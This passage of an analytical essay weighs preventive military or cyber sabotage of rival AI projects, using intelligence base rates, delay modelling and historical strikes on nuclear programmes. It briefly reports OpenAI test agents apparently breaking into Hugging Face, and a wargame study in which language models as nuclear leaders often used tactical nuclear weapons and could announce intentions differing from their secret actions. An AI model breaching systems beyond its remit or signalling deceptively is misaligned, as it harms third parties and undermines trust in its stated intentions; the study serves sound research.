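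Whether the line appears to have been crossed depends heavily on the measure used. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI. An adviser could therefore argue for or against an attack by choosing which figure to cite.

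A looser red line, such as AI agents designing and running their own experiments, would also cover safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, and the agents closed 97 percent. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The project used about $18,000 of computing power, far too little for anyone to notice from outside. A recursion that led to superintelligence would presumably need much more, but its first experiments might be small enough to go unnoticed too.

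All these numbers come from Anthropic itself, and critics doubt its wider claims, according to the headline of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic published the numbers when no government had threatened to bomb it for automating its research. If such figures could trigger an attack, companies would have a strong reason to stop publishing them. Arnold expects that states under threat of sabotage might spread false information to make their progress look slower. What companies disclosed in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what governments could learn once the threat was in force.

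### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good intelligence agency raises mostly false alarms when it is looking for something rare. Suppose 2 percent of a rival's large AI projects are dangerous, and the agency detects 90 percent of those but also raises the alarm over 10 percent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

Out of 1,000 projects, 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. The agency raises the alarm over 18 of the dangerous projects and 98 of the harmless ones, which makes 116 alarms in all. The chance that an alarm is right is

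0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.018 / 0.116,

or about 16 percent. The agency classifies 90 percent of all projects correctly, but five out of six attacks based on its alarms would hit something harmless.

This also changes the casualty calculation. In the original example, an attack broke even if the chance of catastrophe was about 3 percent. If the attack relies on an alarm like this one, it breaks even only if a project that really is dangerous has about a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

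The next table varies the agency's performance while keeping the share of dangerous projects at 2 percent.

| | Dangerous projects detected | Harmless projects flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agency | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| Better at detecting danger | 99% | 10% | 17% |
| More afraid of missing something | 99% | 30% | 6% |
| Better at clearing harmless projects | 90% | 1% | 65% |
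| Needs a second, independent alarm | 81% | 1% | 62% |

Detecting more of the dangerous projects hardly helps, because the harmless ones outnumber them 49 to 1. Better verification helps mainly by clearing harmless projects. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is serving customers removes a false alarm that no number of satellite photographs could rule out. Hendrycks and Khoja mention devices that verify the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Even if these measures cut the false-positive rate to 1 percent, about one alarm in three would still be wrong.

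Arnold points out, however, that officials might expect to lose everything if they miss a real bid for superintelligence, so fear will tempt them to act on weaker evidence. In the table, an agency that does this misses only 1 percent of the dangerous projects, but 94 percent of its alarms are false. He also thinks American analysts have a harder job than their Chinese counterparts, because leading Chinese firms are closely tied to a state that can watch its own people with few restrictions. China's open models help a little, because anyone can download and test them.

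Waiting for a second alarm also reduces the share of dangerous projects detected from 90 to 81 percent. If an attack works four times out of five, the chance of stopping a dangerous project falls from 72 to 65 percent. In the deterrence game, the rival stopped only if that chance was above two thirds, so waiting would be just enough to make it continue. Inspections could avoid this trade-off if they cleared harmless projects without missing more of the dangerous ones.

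The value of a second alarm also depends on whether it is independent of the first. If a spy's report and a satellite photograph both reflect the same purchase of chips, the agency learns nothing new from the second.

### Iraq in 2003

The United States has already fought a preventive war based on wrong intelligence. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American and allied forces invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and essentially destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, although Saddam Hussein hoped to restore his capabilities once sanctions ended. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that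 the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons.

Several of the mistakes could easily happen again with AI. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Department of Energy specialists correctly judged that the tubes were better suited to ordinary rockets. Advanced chips are even more ambiguous, because the same ones can train a dangerous system or run a shopping assistant.

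Analysts also thought they saw more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites. The commission found that this was partly because American satellites had started photographing the sites more often. A government worried about a rival's AI will watch the rival's data centres more closely, and it will see more lorries, cables and cooling towers whether or not anything has changed.

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from one defector, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence held him and would not let the Americans question him directly, but American intelligence issued almost a hundred reports based on his statements. He later admitted making up the story. Information about a secret AI project might likewise come from a single engineer with a grievance or a wish to seem important, and reach the president as if many people had confirmed it.

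After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than intelligence agencies had believed. Analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again and came to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. The surprise over DeepSeek could have a similar effect on analysts of Chinese AI. Saddam made matters worse by staying vague about his weapons, partly because he wanted Iran to fear them. An AI power that exaggerated its progress to impress investors or frighten a neighbour would run the same risk.

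Better verification might not have prevented the Iraq War. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and less than two weeks before the invasion the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. President George W. Bush invaded anyway. Some of his officials wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, so faulty intelligence was only part of the cause. An inspection can stop a mistaken attack only if the attacker will wait for the result and believe it, and a leader who thinks a recursion may finish within weeks will find both difficult.

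The searchers in Iraq could at least establish that the weapons were not there. After an attack on a data centre, the attacker might never learn whether the destroyed project would have become dangerous. The attacker's leaders could keep believing they had prevented a catastrophe, and use the same kind of evidence to justify another attack.

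## What an attack would achieve

Even if the alarm is correct and the bombs hit the data centre, the attack may only delay the rival's AI project. A country that wants the project badly enough can build another data centre and buy more chips. Most arguments for attacking rest on the unstated assumption that a successful strike would end the project.

In the casualty formula, a delay alone removes almost none of the risk. The attack saves lives only if someone uses the time, perhaps to negotiate a treaty or to learn how to control such systems. A government that mainly fears domination benefits more from a delay because it can use the time to finish first, but doing so gives its rival the same reason to bomb it.

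An attack that only delays the project is also a weaker deterrent. In the game, the rival got 10 for finishing its project, and a strike cost it the project and a further 5. Suppose the rival can still finish late after a strike, and finishing late is worth 7. Then even a rival that is certain of an attack expects 7 − 5 = 2 from building, which is better than the 0 it gets by stopping, so making the threat more credible won't deter it.

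A government that wants to permanently deny its rival the capability would have to keep attacking. If each attack delays the rival by two years and carries a 5 percent chance of war, delaying the rival for twenty years takes ten attacks, and the chance of at least one war is about 40 percent.

### A model of the delay

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates that destroying computing capacity would delay an American or Chinese AI project by roughly one to five years.

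The model begins with a forecast of the world's supply of AI chips and each country's share. China's share falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the attack, on the assumption that it loses some access to foreign chips. To reach superintelligence or an earlier milestone, a project needs a certain amount of "effective compute", which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A laboratory that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms therefore needs only half the chips. Efficiency also depends on hardware, because researchers need chips for their experiments. The delay is how much later the project reaches the milestone with an attack than without one.

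Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of the chips in existing data centres would have little effect. To see why, suppose that a country has 100 units of chips and that its stock triples every year, a growth rate invented for illustration.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Attack destroys 90% of the chips | 10 | 210 | 810 |
| The same attack, and no new chips for a year | 10 | 10 | 210 |

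In the model, one year after an attack on its data centres alone, the country has 70 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after two years it has 90 percent. It reaches 300 units only about three months late, because most of the chips it will ever use had not been made at the time of the attack. An attack on the chip supply has a peak effect nearly ten times as large.

Attacking the chip supply works best early, when there is little evidence that the rival's project is dangerous. By the time frightening systems exist, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking supply and data centres together makes the effect last longer but adds little to its peak. Delays are longest when the attacker keeps destroying 90 percent of new capacity every month, which would amount to a continuous bombing campaign. None of the scenarios gives a delay of more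 than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence.

The defender can shorten the delay by nationalising the chips that survive. In the model, the government gives nine tenths of them to the leading company, which uses them all for research. Suppose the company owned a fifth of the country's chips before the attack and used two thirds of those for research, or about 13 percent of the national total. If the attack destroys 80 percent of the country's chips, nine tenths of the remainder is 18 percent of the original total, so the company has more chips for research than before. In the model, nationalising the chips in the month of the attack nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centres and chip supply. After a milder attack, it could even speed up the leading project.

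The model covers only the loss of computing capacity. It leaves out cyberattacks, the loss of researchers, and the war that might follow, which could destroy far more than data centres or frighten both governments into stopping. It also assumes that the defender pays whatever it takes to keep building on schedule. After an attack, investors and insurers might refuse to back new billion-dollar data centres, which would lengthen the delay unless the government made up the money. The short delays near the end depend on AI speeding up AI research. If that feedback is weak, losing chips would cause a longer delay. One to five years is therefore only a rough range, but the model would have to be very wrong for an attack to prevent the capability permanently.

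### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The only real case so far is Iran's attack on data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for the campaign that the United States and Israel had begun the day before. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called the attack the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

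The strikes on Amazon's data centers damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported outages in banking and payments. According to *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* (Moho Amer, 2026), Amazon had fully restored a few services by 3 March, but more than a dozen others were still disrupted. The company already expected recovery to be "prolonged", according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

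Drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain service again later in March, and in April Amazon lost a second group of data centres there, which took the whole Bahrain network offline. On 15 September the company announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still working on the other two Emirati zones.

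Customers with a copy of their data elsewhere could recover within weeks, while the data centers were still not fully working after six months. After the first strike, Amazon advised customers in Bahrain to move, and most did so before the April failure, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel. Most customers in the Emirates were also able to restart in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026).

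These strikes are a poor test of whether bombing can stop an AI project, because they hit commercial cloud sites and Iran was not trying to slow anyone's AI research. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* cites an Iranian news agency's explanation that the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the site's role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon could send its customers elsewhere because it has data centres all over the world, and it plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. A training run that needs a huge number of chips in one place can't move as easily as a bank's payment system, so the quick recovery of Amazon's customers may understate the damage a similar attack would do to a national project. But the slow repairs may overstate it, because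 Amazon was working in a war zone and had safer places to put its money, whereas a government that believed its survival was at stake would rebuild much faster.

The host country's reaction is more informative. The Times of Israel reports that the Emirates are revising their plans for a major AI data centre project and considering dispersed sites and underground or blast-resistant construction. MAIM's supporters want governments to leave their data centres exposed, but a handful of drones led the Emirates to consider protecting theirs.

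### What survives

Amazon's customers recovered because they had copies, and a trained model is easy to copy. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, fit on a few hard drives. So do the saved versions of an unfinished model, which a team can keep in another city. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 for anyone to download, so no attack on China could destroy every copy. A country that had lost most of its chips could still run a few copies of a model and resume training from a saved version.

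The methods would also survive an attack. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Companies now keep more of their methods secret, but thousands of employees know them and take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. An attacker could try to kill the researchers. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, but Iran still had many others, trained over several decades. AI researchers outnumber Iran's nuclear scientists and work in many countries, including the attacker's own.

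Bombing can reliably destroy only an AI project's hardware, which its owners can buy again. The same was largely true of the nuclear programmes that states have attacked. But fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) is much harder to copy than a file, so a nuclear programme should be easier to stop by force than an AI project.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had tried other means first. Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core in France in 1979. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* recounts that in July 1980 Begin sent the Carter administration an emotional appeal to stop shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq.

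Begin acted when he did because he thought he was running out of time. The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) said that the reactor would start up in July or September, and that bombing it after that would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. An Israeli election was also three weeks away, and Begin doubted that his opponent would order the raid. The statement claimed that no foreign experts were hurt, but Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* reports that the attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

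The UN Security Council condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor, but many officials later came to admire it. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that it hardly delayed Iraq at all. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. Estimates of its annual output ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), and even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5. Iraq would also have had to hide the work from international inspectors and from French technicians permanently on site, and France would have cut off the fuel if it had found out.

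*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

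Whether the programme was new depends on what counts as a programme. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, which suggests that Israel had understood his ambitions correctly. But Fields quotes Braut-Hegghammer's article, which describes the effort before the raid as "directionless and disorganized". Israel seems to have misjudged the reactor. It destroyed a site that inspectors could visit, and Iraq moved the work to places they did not know about.

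Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, defended the raid by arguing that a short delay was enough, because it meant that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. That may be true, but Begin could not have planned on it. Iraq lost its programme because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed and had to admit inspectors, who dismantled what they found. Fields thinks that Iraq could otherwise have had a nuclear weapon by the middle or late 1990s.

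### Syria, 2007

Israel attacked again on 6 September 2007, destroying a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria that American officials later described as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush refused. Bush wrote in his memoirs that American intelligence was confident the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Olmert decided not to wait for the reactor to start.

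Israel's attack on the Syrian site could have led to war. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, lists all-out war among the risks of such attacks, especially against a country that borders Israel, as Syria does. Israel said nothing officially about the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to pretend that nothing important had happened. He did not retaliate, and Syria cleared the site.

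Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor is the best case for a preventive attack. There is no good evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor, and the jihadist group Islamic State later held the area. But the circumstances were favorable, because Syria had one reactor, depended on foreign help and had no large body of nuclear engineers. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very hard in any case.

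### Iran, from Stuxnet to open war

Stuxnet, the worm that struck Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, was an attempt to slow Iran's nuclear program without a war. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had created it, though neither has officially admitted this. According to Sanger, American officials hoped it would keep Israel from bombing Iran. Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges around the end of 2009. Sanger also reported that the Obama administration estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a security researcher, disputed this in a 2013 article, pointing out that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium kept growing. She thought the attack had taught Iran to protect its plants.

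However long the worm delayed Iran's nuclear programme, negotiation eventually limited it more. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection. International inspectors were still certifying its compliance when President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran then expanded its programme again. In April 2021, two days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

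Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran might be only months from a bomb, although American intelligence chiefs had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran said the twelve-day war killed more than a thousand of its people.

Estimates of the delay varied widely. Trump said that the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, the director of the CIA said that rebuilding would take years, and in July a Pentagon spokesman gave a figure of close to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) thought that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Some of these estimates measured different things, since rebuilding a large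 plant takes much longer than making one crude bomb from material that survived. The attack shrank the programme but also made it harder to monitor. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the attack. It stopped cooperating with inspectors in July, and in November the IAEA reported that it still could not verify where the uranium was.

Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, warned that Israel might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. Navon (2025), in *Diplomacy Has Never Prevented Nuclear Proliferation*, argued that only force, or the threat of it, has ever stopped a state from going nuclear. Navon's claim is too strong, because South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, their protector, which had no need to threaten to bomb them. Chellaney's "inevitable" is also too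 strong, because a government that expects another attack may decide that a bomb is not worth the risk.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first attack. This shows how soon attackers may feel they have to fight again, even after a large and tactically successful attack. It doesn't prove that the first attack failed, because the two countries had other quarrels with Iran besides its nuclear programme.

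### Sixteen attacks compared

The effect of a single attack is easy to dispute, because nobody knows what the target would have done without it. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) therefore examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attacker missed or did not know where the important sites were.

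Evidence on peacetime attacks is thin. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two since 1941, Osirak and al-Kibar, and Reiter would deny that the first achieved much. States are also more likely to attack when they expect to succeed, so the record probably makes attacks look more effective than they would be against a typical programme.

The reasons Fuhrmann and Kreps give for past success are more useful for thinking about AI than the average. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work in one place, and both relied on foreign suppliers, some of whom lost interest after the attack. Iran had spread out its sites and could rebuild with its own engineers. The United States and China look much more like Iran, since each has many large data centres and plenty of experts. China does depend on foreign chips, so an attack that frightened off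 its suppliers might hurt it for longer, but Washington can restrict chip sales without an attack. An attacker would find its targets more easily than the Allies did in Iraq in 1991, because the largest data centres are hard to hide.

Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, also found that fear of retaliation does not seem to stop states from attacking nuclear programmes when they feel threatened enough. This might encourage someone who wants to make a credible threat over AI. But the targets they studied did not yet have nuclear weapons, so the finding is weak evidence about how a government would behave towards a nuclear-armed rival.

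In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country's response to an attack depends on how far its nuclear programme has advanced. A country that has barely started may give up because rebuilding looks too expensive, one partway along could give up or speed up, and one that has already mastered the technology may speed up. If AI follows the same pattern, an attack would work best against a minor power with a single data centre full of smuggled chips, which is close to the case Yudkowsky describes. It would work worst against the United States or China.

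Kreps and Fuhrmann call their main result a paradox because the attacks that delayed a programme came well before the threat was imminent, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. In the delay model, too, attacks on the chip supply achieve most when the rival's AI is still immature. A government that acted on these findings would have to start a war over chips before anyone could prove what the rival would use them for.

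## How a limited attack could become a wider war

When Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria, neither country could hit back hard, and neither raid led to a war. The United States and China, by contrast, can destroy each other's cities. The casualty formula reduced the danger of a wider war to a single number, *q*, but several things would have to go wrong in turn before sabotage of a data centre led to nuclear war, and governments could stop the process at each point.

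### From a spoiled training run to a nuclear alert

Chinese hackers might get into the power controls of an American data centre and ruin a training run without killing anyone. When engineers found the malicious code, the president would want to know who put it there. It could have been China, Russia, a criminal gang, a business rival, or an AI system that nobody had told to attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI says it took about a week to find that its agents were probably responsible. Predd and colleagues ran a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker was one of the main things participants needed to do before they could shape an international response.

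The president may also identify the attacker correctly but misread its purpose. If the same power grid serves an air base, the code could look like preparation for war. The attacker can reduce this danger by keeping its tools away from anything the military uses, and the victim can wait for better evidence. Waiting has little downside unless the victim expects another attack.

If the president blames Beijing, she could retaliate by sabotaging a Chinese training run. But Karl Mueller argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a threat to punish such attacks would probably have to go beyond tit-for-tat damage to the attacker's AI industry. The country that is behind in AI also has less to lose from trading sabotage. So she might disable Chinese satellites or shut down a port instead. Chinese leaders,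 who thought their own attack was mild, would see this as the start of a new and larger conflict. She could avoid this by responding in kind and telling Beijing that the matter is closed, though such a mild response might not deter the next attack.

Both governments would now expect more attacks. The United States might put bombers on alert and send submarines to sea. These are sensible precautions, but a country about to strike would take them too. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the collection, doubts that a leader would plan a nuclear first strike even if AI made one look more promising. He thinks the greater risk is that two governments in a crisis each fear that the other will strike first. To reduce this fear, they can talk directly and choose precautions that protect their weapons without making them quicker to fire.

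Finally, a leader may act because he expects to lose the means to do so. Fearon points out that a cyberattack could disable a country's nuclear communications only temporarily, so an attacker that wanted to disarm its enemy permanently would have to follow up with missiles or overthrow the government. A leader who suddenly loses contact with his missile forces therefore has reason to expect missiles, and he may fire while he can. He can wait if he is confident that enough of his weapons would survive, but a country has to build such forces years before the crisis.

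If each of these four steps has a 50 percent chance of following the one before it, sabotage has about a 6 percent chance (0.5⁴) of ending in a nuclear strike. Halving the chance of any one step halves the overall chance. The later steps are probably harder to prevent, because by then leaders are frightened and short of time.

### Risk as a threat and risk as a restraint

The danger of escalation can frighten a rival into stopping, as in Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance," but it can also persuade the government that made the threat not to carry it out.

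In the game, it can be hard to deter the rival with a risk of war without also deterring the defender from attacking. Suppose an attack stops the rival's project 60 percent of the time, and its only other harm is a chance *q* of starting a war in which each side loses 200. As before, if the rival finishes, it gains 10 and the defender loses 10. A rival that is sure of an attack expects 4 − 200*q* from building, so it stops only if *q* is above 2 percent. The defender expects −4 − 200*q* from attacking and −10 from holding back, so it attacks only if *q* is below 3 percent.

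The threat therefore works, and is worth carrying out, only when the risk of war is between 2 and 3 percent. If the attack succeeds half the time, that range shrinks to a single value, 2.5 percent. Nobody can estimate the risk of a war that precisely, let alone adjust it.

A defender with more to fear from the rival's success will accept a higher risk of a wider war. If that success would mean a loss of 50, the defender will attack at any risk below 15 percent. Pre-commitment is attractive because it lets a government bind itself to attack even above its limit, but the government then has to run a risk that it would have refused when the time came.

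### Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He had warned publicly in September that he would not accept them, and he now told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care. At first he was inclined to bomb the missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to hit many more targets without warning, and some of them wanted to invade afterward.

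General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that the air strike could destroy at most 90 percent of the known missiles. If there were 30, that would leave three, and their crews might fire them at American cities. Kennedy also expected Khrushchev to respond in Berlin, where Soviet and East German forces surrounded a small Western garrison. He told the Joint Chiefs that if the Soviets took the city, he could respond only with nuclear weapons.

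Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war. From 24 October the navy would turn back ships carrying weapons to Cuba. The blockade killed nobody and left Khrushchev to decide whether to challenge it. Kennedy could still order an air strike later, which could not be undone once carried out.

The quarantine did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba, and Soviet crews kept working on them. Kennedy still needed Khrushchev to believe that an attack might follow. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed four days earlier that the United States would respond to such an attack by destroying the missile site responsible. Kennedy decided to wait. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without permission from Moscow, so retaliation would have punished a decision that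 Khrushchev had not made. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

The Americans had also underestimated the danger of an invasion. They did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had nearly a hundred smaller nuclear weapons, some intended for use against a landing, so an adviser estimating *q* in 1962 would have set it too low.

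In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the Cuban missile crisis as a reason to think a state might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that appeared harmless, but think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

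Kennedy did run that risk, but he looked for the option that carried the least of it, and he backed away from a response his advisers had settled on in advance. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, also thought the missiles barely changed the military balance. A president who believed a rival was about to gain permanent dominance might be less patient. The closest equivalent of the quarantine would be to stop shipments of advanced chips, which would also leave the rival with what it already had.

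### Would cyber sabotage stay below the threshold of war?

Cyberattacks have rarely led to war, which is the main evidence for Stokes's view that states tolerate them up to a point. Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with a military attack on the United States or Israel. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike and American forces carried out a cyberattack instead. In survey experiments by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to use force in response to a cyberattack than to a conventional attack with comparable effects.

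But Iran probably did retaliate for Stuxnet in other ways. In 2012 a computer virus wiped tens of thousands of machines at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company of Saudi Arabia, which nobody had accused of making Stuxnet. That same year, hackers began to overwhelm the websites of American banks. American officials blamed Iran for both. Governments have also responded to hacking with military force. In May 2019, during fighting with the Palestinian group Hamas, Israel destroyed a building in Gaza from which it said Hamas had tried to launch a cyberattack.

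Past restraint after cyberattacks is weak evidence of how a superpower would react to one that stopped its most important AI project, partly because most cyberattacks have achieved little. Stopping such a project would be a strategic success of a kind that hardly any state has experienced. Publicly known operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, and Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, identifies three characteristics that have largely confined them to tactical uses. He expects AI to change all three, though not equally.

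A government that mistakes sabotage of its training run for a bug will not retaliate. If it discovers the sabotage months later, it may wonder what else the attacker has hidden in its networks. Fearon suggests that this kind of doubt could mildly favour peace if both sides felt it, because neither could trust a complicated military operation to work. That reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to start a war, but one that already expects to be attacked might want to use its weapons before they fail.

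So a small act of sabotage probably would stay below the threshold, but the decisive kind that MAIM may need might not.

### How China has reacted

A Global Times editorial on the CNAS report called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed the think tank's closeness to the government, noting that Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated White House policy on the region, helped to found it. It said Stokes's "extreme ideas" might one day become official policy. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could count as a strategic threat. It promised that China would "not let this fantasy succeed" but did not say what China would do.

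An editorial, even in a state-run newspaper, is not a government statement and is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would do in a crisis. But if they read American planning exercises as the editorial does, publicising those exercises to deter Beijing might instead persuade it to hide its data centres.

Chinese scholars have also argued for talks. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, accepts that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but points out that instability in one country can quickly spread across borders. It calls for AI safety to be an important subject in high-level meetings between China and the United States. The Chinese government publicly takes the same position, so the text does not show how Chinese strategists would respond to a threat of sabotage.

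Like Delaney, Mueller thinks Beijing might prefer copying American AI to attacking it. He adds that Chinese leaders might expect to make better use of the technology, and might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. If he is right, American hackers are more likely than Chinese hackers to start the sequence described above.

### What exercises and simulations show

In RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, participants advising the president learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for help. In the six runs Predd and colleagues reported on, participants who thought getting to AGI first would bring a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, even though these would have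 required cutting short the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

This supports the idea that beliefs about AI drive escalation, since everyone had received the same news. It doesn't show what would have happened next, because the second turn brought news from an American company instead of Beijing's reply. By October 2025, according to Girven, RAND had run its nine AGI scenarios 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 people per two-hour session. The sessions give officials useful experience, but each lasts about as long as a single meeting in a real crisis.

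Language models can play for much longer. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three of them act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match, from a list of 30 that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Now and then the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

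| | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 games | 2 of 6 | 86% of games | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

The models constantly threatened each other, but the threats seldom worked. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, and no model ever chose one. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting position, which the models did in 7 percent of their turns.

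Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all of them, but when a scenario set a time limit, it used nuclear weapons in every game. A government that believes its rival is weeks from superintelligence also faces a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

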